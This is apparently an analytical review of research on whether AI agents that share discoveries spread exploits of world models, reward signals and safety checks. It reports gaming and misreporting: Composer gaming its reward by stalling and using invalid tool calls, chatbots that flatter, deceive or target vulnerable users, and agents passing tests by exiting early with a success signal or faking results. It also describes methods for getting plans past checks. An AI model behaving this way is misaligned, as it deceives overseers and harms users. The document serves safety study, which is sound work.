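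Fixed-format messages are easier to review because they leave less room for unexpected content. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve other agents. The agents never see the held-out test cases or the details of failures, and the coordinating program extracts only the pass rate. In the largest trial, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, the pass rates rose by 11.1 and 10.5 percentage points respectively, so the improvement was probably real. A pass rate on 19 cases can take only 20 values, so it conveys at most 4.3 bits per round. Most of the other trials had held-out sets of four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything except gross failure.

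Another possible rule is to let instances share facts about the task, such as that a customer's office closes at five, but hold back facts about the world model and the checks. This might be more useful than a rule that allows all facts and blocks only strategies, such as how to get a plan through the safety check, because some facts reveal most of a strategy. If an instance records that "the check doesn't look at log files," any capable instance can work out how to use that. Developers would want to see the withheld notes themselves, since they show where the world model is wrong.

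### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Content filters have a further weakness when the channel is deployment training, because a model can pick up traits from text that doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they trained another copy of the model on the rest. That copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. They also trained a model to be broadly misaligned, and the misalignment passed to its copies through numbers.

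*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a model's paraphrases of ordinary sentences can pass its preferences to a copy. A model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased neutral sentences, and an AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a copy on the rest increased its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The increase was still 18 points when every sentence was unpleasant about dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

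Reviewers could hardly have caught this by reading the data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate the numbers produced by a model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. One-digit numbers also carried more of the trait than three-digit numbers, the opposite of what they expected, so a narrow message format does not necessarily block this channel.

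The effect varies by model and by trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in a Qwen model, weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new training tasks, but its strength differed greatly between traits. When the task was to write summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also increase, so a test for only the original trait may miss them.

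The main challenge comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In the open models the team tested, the effect depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 1% under different ones. A developer who updates all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk, although the tested models were small.

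The traits in these experiments were mostly simple preferences, so the results may not extend to a plan with several exact steps. A general tendency to look for flaws in checks seems more likely to spread this way than a particular exploit. Repeated training does not necessarily strengthen such a tendency. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another team's experiment in which seven traits faded or held steady over successive rounds, except in rare runs where the model's writing also got worse. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly. This is practical for deployment training because the developer usually has the model that wrote the transcripts.

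### What private training costs

Developers could also make the training itself differentially private by limiting how far each example can move the weights and adding noise to every update. No single piece of data then has much influence on the new weights, but the model becomes less useful. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with one billion parameters, this way from the start and judged it to be about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A company that wants its agents to compete with the best models could not accept that loss for its main training. It might accept a smaller loss by applying private training only to the data from deployment.

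VaultGemma's guarantee also applies only to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its ε of 2 means that one sequence can make any outcome of training at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny δ. An agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens fills 98 sequences, which raises the limit to a factor of e^196, too large to rule anything out. To protect against what a single instance discovers, the developer would have to treat its whole transcript as one record, which requires more noise or many more transcripts. Even then, an exploit that appears in thousands of transcripts would pass into the new model.

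No developer appears to have announced an agent memory with a privacy budget of this kind. The closest systems are research set-ups such as that of Bertran and colleagues, which limit feedback for one project at a time and start again with the next.

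## The case that shared discoveries repair the model faster than they exploit it

A filter that keeps exploits out of a shared store can also keep out evidence that the world model is wrong. Some developers would rather let instances share that evidence, because instances that use a shared exploit produce more of it. If 10,000 instances carry out the same overrated plan, 10,000 outcomes fall short of the prediction, and somebody is likely to notice soon. A single isolated instance could go on using the plan for months. On this view, how quickly the developer can correct the error behind an exploit matters more than how many instances learn of it.

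### Using each counterexample to correct the model

Engineers who check computer chips have long repaired models in this way. A chip with 500 one-bit memory cells can be in up to 2^500 states, far too many to examine one by one, so engineers check a simpler model that lumps many states together. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the choice of which states to lump:

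1. The program builds a coarse model that allows everything the real design can do, and possibly more.
2. It checks the specification against the coarse model. If the specification holds there, it also holds for the real design, and the work is done.
3. If not, the program takes a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the specification, and replays it on the real design.
4. If the real design can follow those steps, the program has found a bug. If it can't, the lumping caused a false alarm, so the program splits the group of states responsible and returns to step 2.

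One of their examples is a traffic light that should always turn red again. The coarse model lumps green and yellow into one state called "go". Since "go" can follow "go", the light in the model might never turn red. The real light can't stay in "go" forever, so the program splits "go" into green and yellow, and the false alarm disappears.

Each false alarm makes the model finer, and a design has a finite number of states, so if every counterexample is a path or a loop, the process must end with a proof or a real bug. Clarke and colleagues tried this method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two other checking programs had failed to verify. After three refinements, the method found a bug nobody had known about.

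This guarantee doesn't carry over to most world models. The coarse model of a chip errs only by allowing behavior that the real chip can't produce, so its errors cause false alarms during the check. An exploit usually comes from an omission, like the black ice missing from the car's model, so the plan passes the check and no counterexample appears. Clarke and colleagues could also replay every counterexample on a complete description of the chip, but the only complete test of a plan in the world may be to carry it out. Deployment matters so much to this view because it supplies counterexamples that checks inside the model would miss.

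Some recent methods correct world models with outside evidence. *PatchWorld* (2026) does this for world models written as computer programs. When a program mispredicts a recorded step, a validator classifies the mistake and a language model proposes a small change to the code. The system keeps the change only if it improves predictions for the recorded data. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot world models that predict success for actions that fail. Researchers trained the models on altered replays whose outcomes they had checked by execution, and the models got better at telling success from failure. Lower optimism alone doesn't prove a repair, because a model that simply predicted failure more often would also look less optimistic. It is also unclear whether the repaired models help robots act better.

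A shared library can speed up such work. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), coding agents work in parallel on programs that correct a robot's failures. They save each successful program in a shared library, along with the kind of failure it addresses, and other agents adapt it to new scenes.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Deployment training is a good test of this view because the same updates can spread an exploit to every later copy or remove it from all of them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes an unusually fast version. Composer is the coding agent in Cursor's programming tool. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then deploys the new version if it passes a set of tests. Each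 cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer to different groups of users. With the new training, the number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two exploits. Both relied on flaws in the reward, so they are proxies for errors in a world model. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then never counted against it. The engineers fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

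The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it lost no reward for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more common in this kind of training but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users complain if their code doesn't work. Each attempted exploit, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". Both examples support them, since in each case one discovery led to a correction for every user. But their argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both exploits appeared because it didn't. The engineers could see the second exploit in a simple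 statistic, the rate of edits. An exploit that doesn't change such statistics might produce no report. The paper also doesn't say how many versions had either exploit. At one version every five hours, a fault that lasted a week could affect more than 30 versions.

More capable models also find new exploits after engineers have fixed the old ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools, but this was during training, when it could inspect everything the model did.

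### When users like the fault

People report a bug only when they are unhappy with the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

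Users who tested the update before its general release liked it. The automated evaluations also looked good, though none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Wide use exposed the fault within days and led to a lasting repair, as supporters of open channels would predict. But the small trial had missed it, because the people who could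 have reported the fault were rewarding it.

The two cases differ mainly in what users could see. A programmer finds out fairly soon that an edit doesn't work. Someone who receives flattering advice may not connect it with a bad decision weeks later, and may never have reason to complain.

### Common discoveries grow and rare ones fade

Deployment training spreads a discovery by making rewarded behavior more likely, rather than by copying the discovery as a shared notebook does. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe this process for an earlier model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The model varies its suggestions at random, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for no suggestion. The average reward for a suggestion with probability p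 of acceptance is then 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates that the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Each update averages over all requests, so a trick's influence depends on how often it occurs. In a batch of a million requests, a trick that appears in 1% of them has 10,000 times the weight of one that appears once. In the simplest form of this training, where the model chooses between a trick and its usual behaviour, a trick used once in 10,000 cases takes about 100 times as long to double in frequency as an equally rewarding trick used once in 100. Training therefore dilutes a discovery made by a single instance, although the same discovery could quickly reach every instance through shared text.

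By contrast, training amplifies common patterns. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training raised the share of responses containing the word from 0.72% to 2.0% with a small weight on hearts, and to 2.8% with a larger one. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished. Heart reactions still rose by 28% in a live test, which would have looked like a success to a developer who tracked only hearts, but the score for helpfulness fell by 16%.

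Developers can also reverse the dilution by accident. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% in the data for the model that predicts hearts. Anything unusual in those messages therefore had about 100 times as much weight as it would have had in ordinary traffic.

Dilution also fails if a model can tell where a rare trick will work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who came for therapy. 2% of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with the other 98%. The majority's ratings didn't correct this, because the chatbot could treat the two groups differently.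 Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts at repair sometimes made the behaviour harder to notice. In another test by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot lied to users about whether a booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. The users were simulated, so these results show that such targeting can happen, but not how common it is.

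Averaging can also dilute reports of harm. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and causes a serious failure in the other, while the honest method always earns 0.9. If the failure scores −1, the lowest possible reward, the trick averages 0.98 and training favours it. If the failure scored −50, the trick would average 0.49 and training would favour the honest method. Mistakes within a single long task can be diluted in a similar way. Cursor notes that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so it trained Composer 2.5 with feedback aimed at the step where a mistake occurred.

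### What happens over many rounds of repair

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, covering 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters. Meta released the last eight to the public, and seven of them increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12. A scoring model trained on user conversations rated its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but in the live test, one measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. A second scoring model, trained on Meta's internal conversations, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time.

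The team concluded that it had overfitted to the first scoring model and decided to keep that preference rate below 65% in future. The next three versions improved engagement again. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, which is fair for engagement, though a more engaging chatbot is not necessarily better for its users. Their remedy was partly to limit the search by selecting less strongly for the scoring model's approval, rather than relying on retraining to remove its errors. They had reason to be careful, because scoring models trained on earlier data predicted people's preferences in later live chats barely better than chance.

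Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated repair in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, in which a small scorer imitated a larger one. In each of four rounds, they retrained the small scorer on the larger one's judgments of a language model's latest answers, then trained the language model against it. The language model exploited the scorer less after each round, but most versions of the experiment improved little after the third, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

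Retraining the scorer on data from all the rounds worked best, which supports keeping a permanent record of past exploits. But even with a corrected scorer, the language model often failed to recover from early exploitation when Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's weights. Starting each round from the original model was more reliable. A developer who fixes a safety check may therefore also have to discard the model versions that learned to get around it.

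### A race between spread and repair

The harm an exploit does before it is repaired depends on how fast it spreads, how soon someone notices it and how long the repair then takes. Suppose each use has a 1% chance of being noticed, and each instance uses the exploit once a day. On average, someone notices after 100 uses. If only the instance that found the exploit uses it, and the repair takes a day, that instance will use it about 101 times over more than three months.

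If 10,000 instances share the exploit, they use it 100 times in about 14 minutes. They then use it another 10,000 times during the day that the repair takes, for a total of about 10,100. If the operator can stop all of them within five minutes after the first 100 uses, they use it only about 35 more times, for a total of about 135, however long the repair takes.

In general, if someone notices each use with probability d, and N instances continue for T days afterwards, the expected number of uses is 1/d + NT. The chance of noticing makes a large difference:

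| Chance that someone notices a use | One instance, halt after a day | 10,000 instances, halt after a day | 10,000 instances, halt after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 10,010 | 45 |
| 1% | 101 | 10,100 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 11,000 | 1,035 |
| 0.001% | 100,001 | 110,000 | 100,035 |

In the last row, a quick halt hardly helps, because nearly all the uses happen before anyone notices. The fleet would make that many uses in only ten days. A lone instance would take 274 years, so its exploit would do little harm even if nobody ever discovered it.

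Sharing doesn't reduce the number of uses in any of these cases. With a 1% chance of notice and a five-minute halt, it adds about 34 uses to a lone finder's total, but the error is noticed within minutes instead of months. That can be worthwhile if the same error could do more harm later, for example because the company plans to give its agents more dangerous work.

A developer can get part of this benefit without letting instances share exploits. Instances could report failed predictions to the developer but receive nothing from one another. If 200 isolated instances found the exploit independently, they would use it about 100 times in the half day before someone noticed and 200 more times during a one-day repair. That total of about 300 is far fewer than 10,100. The case for open channels is therefore much stronger for error reports than for plans that exploit the errors.

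The halts in the real cases also took much longer than five minutes. If only a new version can stop an exploit, and releasing it takes five hours as Cursor's does, the total in the example is about 2,200 uses. OpenAI took about two days from recognising the problem to finish restoring the old model, which would mean about 20,000 uses, although its change of instructions reduced the effect sooner. Releasing each version to a tenth of the instances first would reduce the total for a one-day repair from 10,100 to 1,100, provided the trial reveals the fault, which it did not for GPT-4o.

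Repair therefore has the advantage when failures are easy to see, the operator can halt the exploit within minutes, and the harm is reversible. Coding nearly meets the first and third conditions, since programs often fail visibly and programmers can undo a bad edit. OpenAI could restore its old model, but it could not undo decisions that users had already made on the new one's advice. If each use of an exploit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the 135 uses that would still occur with a five-minute halt would carry a 13% risk. Developers have to find the error behind such an exploit before deployment.

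## Can errors in a world model be found, reused and combined?

Whether instances need isolation, a filter or only individual limits depends on the kinds of errors in a world model. If a bounded search seldom finds an error, limiting each instance prevents much of the harm. If an exploit that one instance finds also works for the others, sharing multiplies the harm. And if small errors can add up to a large one, connected instances may find exploits that none of them could find alone.

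### Agents find errors without looking for them

The best-known early example is an agent that learned to cheat at a game inside its own world model. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, where the player tries to survive monsters' fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. The network learned from recordings of random play, and a second, very small network then learned to play inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. When the imitation had the least randomness, the agent survived for 2,086 steps on average, but in the real game it lasted only 193, slightly less than random play.

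Adding randomness to the imitation made such tricks less reliable. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. With a little more randomness, its survival in the real game fell to 753 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber also point out that their agent could read the model's internal state, which gave it more to manipulate than a player who sees only the screen would have.

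An experiment suggests that this kind of exploitation can be hard to notice. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, built a world model of a battle game with ten heroes, trained an agent only inside it and tested the agent in the real game. In two training runs, the agent repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to eight or fewer within four to six updates. No measurement taken inside the model showed the collapse. The agent was learning to avoid fights, which looked more effective in the model than it was in the real game.

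The model was most wrong about situations that the agent's own play led to. It predicted about the right number of destroyed towers for the games it had trained on, but 1.79 times too many for the final agent's games. Retraining the model on the agent's latest real games brought that error within 16% and raised the share of real games won by 9.2 percentage points. This supports the view that outcomes from use can repair a world model where it matters. However, the project used about 46,000 real games, and losing a game does no harm. Kieto also had to add a penalty for moving too far from the best agent so far, which limits the search.

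*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that errors of this sort nearly always exist. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy, or rule for choosing actions, above a better one. If an agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, any model that doesn't rank all policies correctly must put some pair in the wrong order, unless it rates every policy the same. This holds even among policies close to the best. The theorem gives no estimate of how large the mistake is or how hard it would be to find.

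### Language models that predict what a command will do

An agent that works on a computer can use a language model as its world model. Before running a command, it asks the model what would happen and goes ahead only if the prediction looks safe. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) studies how such checks fail. In one illustration, a clean-up script relies on a setting that exists on many test servers but not on the agent's machine. The model assumes the setting exists and predicts a harmless result, but the script actually deletes system files.

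Imgrund and colleagues sort the causes of wrong predictions into seven categories and regard four as fundamental. Nobody can predict the running time of every possible program without running it. When several processes run at once, their order may not be determined until they run. A model also can't know every detail of a particular machine, such as its software versions, and it can't know the current state of a network. The other three are weaknesses of today's language models that developers could in principle fix. Models can lose count in long outputs, mistake unusual code for a familiar routine, and obey instructions hidden in data.

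To measure the failures, they had a free language model write 100 short scripts for each category. They ran the scripts in a sandbox and compared the results with the predictions of two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. The table shows how often the predicted output was wrong.

| Cause | Fundamental? | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Yes | 52% | 69% |
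| Chance and order of events | Yes | 69% | 91% |
| Missing knowledge of the machine | Yes | 59% | 91% |
| State of the outside world | Yes | 95% | 89% |
| Long outputs | No | 75% | 84% |
| Misleading code | No | 9% | 69% |
| Hidden instructions | No | 4% | 45% |

The 95% figure overstates the danger, because any difference from the real output counted as a failure, even a harmless one. The models did better at predicting the exit code, which shows whether a script finished normally. Qwen-AgentWorld got it right for 91% of scripts and Code World Model for 77%.

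More worryingly, the mistakes tended to make scripts look safer than they were. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 97% of scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. Code World Model was right for only 1% of that second group. Both models also underestimated running times in 95% of cases. An agent that runs every script that passes the check would therefore run many that the check was meant to stop.

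Finding these errors took no trial and error against the world models. The free language model wrote its scripts from general descriptions of each category, so limiting the number of plans an instance may score would not have prevented any of them. Such a description fits in a sentence, and any instance that reads it in a shared store could write similar scripts. However, Imgrund and colleagues did not attack a complete agent system, and they know of no public one that relies on such a world model.

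The check can also leak information. To predict the next result, the model keeps a record of everything that has happened on the machine, including secrets that someone has since deleted. Imgrund and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover a secret by watching which commands the check allows. If several instances used one model with a common history, they could learn about one another's work in the same way.

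Research on such text-based world models is still early. Imgrund and colleagues found that earlier work on attacks mainly covered robots and other physical control tasks. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, warns more generally that accurate predictions don't show that a world model is safe. It also notes that agents trained on imagined experience can keep the model's biases after they stop consulting it.

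### A weakness that was expensive to find and cheap to use

The game of Go offers better evidence on whether others can reuse an exploit. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It uses the exact rules to compute how each move changes the board, but its neural network can wrongly estimate who is winning. These errors are therefore a proxy for errors in a world model.

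Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The training took about 2,223 days on one graphics processor (GPU), or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

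One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the recorded games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People seem to have applied the trick to new opponents more successfully than the attacker did, probably because they could adapt it.

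Suppose each instance in a fleet can use at most 100 GPU-days. No instance could have trained the attacker alone, but 23 could have done it one after another, each continuing from the previous one's partly trained network. The rest of the fleet could then have exploited the weakness with almost no extra effort. Without a directed search, the weakness might have stayed hidden much longer. Many people had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used it before.

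KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and a later version won all 50 test games against the original attacker at a low search setting. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker used a variation of the same trick to win 47% of its games against that version at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried stronger defences. They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 search steps per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. A Go program with a different type of neural network lost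 78% of its games to an adapted attacker. The newest KataGo version they tested, from May 2024, lost 56%.

These results support parts of both the case for repair and the case against sharing. Repairing a known exploit took relatively little computing; in the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. But the repairs didn't remove the underlying weakness, and the new attackers all started from networks trained for earlier attacks. A shared store of old exploits could give instances a similar head start after each repair. The comparison is limited because these attackers trained only to win and could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, while most instances in a fleet would have other work to do.

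### Exploits that combine several weaknesses

The most detailed evidence on combination comes from flaws in the infrastructure used to test AI agents, not from errors in world models. For *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), three people reviewed each of 456 agent runs on three benchmarks and traced every exploit from the weakness that made it possible to the false score. They found 419 exploits in 314 of the runs. Of these exploits, 110 began with one weakness and ended with another, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses belonged to different classes.

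For example, an agent might first gain control of a file that the test relies on and then use it to report a false score. Access to hidden information was the first link in 69 cases and the last in four. Flaws in how the test recorded scores or handled failures were the first link in five cases and the last in 77. In a theorem-proving task, an agent used the file it submitted to switch off part of the proof checker. The checker then accepted an invalid proof, even though it ran in a separate environment as its designers intended. A shared store that admits only machine-checked proofs would also have to prevent submissions from disabling parts of its checker.

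If ten known weaknesses can start an exploit and ten can complete one, they can be combined in up to 100 ways. As in the five-step example, instances that each know only half of an exploit could complete it through a shared store. But developers can also block many exploits by fixing one weakness. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the checker in a separate environment would have removed 82–95% of tasks' exposure to four of their seven classes of weakness. It would not have helped with tests that treated a failure as a success or measured the wrong thing.

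All these chains arose within single runs, so they show that agents can combine weaknesses, but not that they need one another's discoveries to do so. The 456 runs were selected from more than 31,000 and include exploits that researchers deliberately provoked, so they don't show how often agents cheat. Some agents also relied on weaknesses that the tests didn't have. This happened in about half of the 43% of cases where reviewers could not assign a standard cause. Notes from such runs would send other instances after false leads.

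### How small errors add up over a long plan

Errors in a world model can also accumulate within one plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the most by which the model can misstate the probability of any outcome of a single step, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Call a mistake serious if the model prefers one policy by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε. No serious mistake is possible if the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that count, is at most

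H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If δ is 1% and ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A safe horizon of 101 steps requires a δ of 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate.

This guarantee covers every policy, so it holds no matter how many plans the instances compare or share. A developer who could prove that δ is small enough would not need to limit the search to prevent serious mistakes. But δ is the worst error over all situations and actions, so it may be close to 1 if the model leaves out something like black ice. The safe horizon then shrinks to about 1 + ε, or two steps in this example.

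### How the largest errors grow with the number of candidates

A fleet that pools its plans chooses from more candidates, and how much this adds to the overrating of the chosen plan depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors average zero and large ones become rare at least as quickly as under a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best-scoring of k candidates is overrated on average by at most s√(2 ln k), the estimate Jia and colleagues gave. This bound holds even if the errors are correlated.

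To see why, take any positive number t. Then e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all k candidates, and each term in that sum averages at most e^(t²s²/2). The largest error therefore averages at most (ln k)/t + ts²/2. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/s, and substituting that value gives the bound.

If errors are like this, the bound rises only from 3.0s to 5.3s when 10,000 instances with 100 plans each pool their plans once. In an adaptive search, however, k has to include every plan the search might have reached, as with a reused test set. After a million attempts that each depend on whether the earlier ones beat the best score so far, k can be about 2^1,000,000, which makes the bound about 1,177s, too large to be useful.

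Pooling even once can do more damage with other kinds of errors. In the last two rows below, errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. In the power-law example, doubling the size of a large error makes it about one-eighth as likely.

| Type of error | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve or thinner tail (upper bound) | 3.0s | 4.3s | 5.3s |
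| Exponential tail | 4.2s | 8.8s | 13.4s |
| Power law | 5.5s | 32s | 155s |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines errors as heavy-tailed if very large ones are more common than under any exponential curve. Exponential errors are therefore light-tailed, although they exceed the bell-curve bound. No similar bound holds in general for heavy-tailed errors. The paper also proves that if scores are heavy-tailed, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from its trusted policy, by choosing hugely overrated plans only slightly more often.

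When errors are heavy-tailed, limiting how much more likely any single plan can become is much safer than limiting KL divergence, which is an average. Raising a plan's probability from one in a billion to one in 1,000 takes only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. If 10,000 instances each made one choice at that probability, they would carry out the plan ten times on average. A top-1% quantilizer could not raise the plan's probability above one in ten million.

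The tails also affect whether selection still finds good plans. If errors are independent of the plans' true values and have much heavier tails, plans with extremely high scores are worth no more than average. If the errors are independent and their tails are thin enough, and there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the selected plans keep getting better as selection gets stronger. This result depends on independence, because if only mediocre plans have large errors, selecting for the highest score will mostly find mediocre plans, even if the errors are light-tailed.

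Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score language models' answers, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is only indirect evidence about world models. Even for reward models, light tails don't rule out harm from strong selection, which Gao and colleagues found lowered the answers' true rating. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that experiment were not independent of the answers' true quality.

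Like other tests on ordinary plans, such sampling can miss rare errors. If a world model badly overrates one plan in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 plans has a 74% chance of containing no overrated plan. The largest samples Kwa and colleagues used were that size. Capping the score limits how much the model can overrate a plan, but doesn't stop an overrated plan from scoring highest. The Doom agent's score was capped at 2,100, and its exploit still scored nearly that much.

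## Do discoveries spread between today's AI agents?

The chained exploits in the previous section all arose within single runs. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether exploits also pass from one agent to another. The agents in all of these experiments gamed a test or a score on coding or research tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about errors in a world model.

### From small models to large ones

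In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first produced agents that cheat by training four small open models on competitive programming problems and rewarding them for passing an automated test with three known weaknesses. A submission could end the test program early with a success signal, return an object that counts as equal to any answer, or add a settings file that makes failed tests show up as passed. Before this training, the models read about 47,000 synthetic documents that described such tricks and called them misaligned, but all four still learned to use them.

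A submission counts as a confirmed hack if it contains one of the tricks, passes the ordinary test, and fails a stricter test that runs the program directly and compares its answers with the correct ones. The stricter test is needed because a program can contain a trick and still be correct. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label.

Two of the trained models then served as sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added the settings file, and the other, based on Gemma 3 12B, mostly ended the test early. A clean model, which had not had this training, read three, five or ten of a source's passing solutions to other problems, presented as the work of the clean model's own team. It then attempted a new problem. After Claude Opus 4.7 read ten solutions from the Qwen source, 84.9% of its submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 17.4% for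 Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's resistance weakened when it got feedback. In a second test, a clean model that failed a problem saw the error messages and could try again for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5 produced at least one hack on 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first. The table shows how selected models responded to the Qwen source in four set-ups.

| Clean model | Ten solutions | Ten solutions, then error messages | Shared memory | Source writes the plans |
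|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
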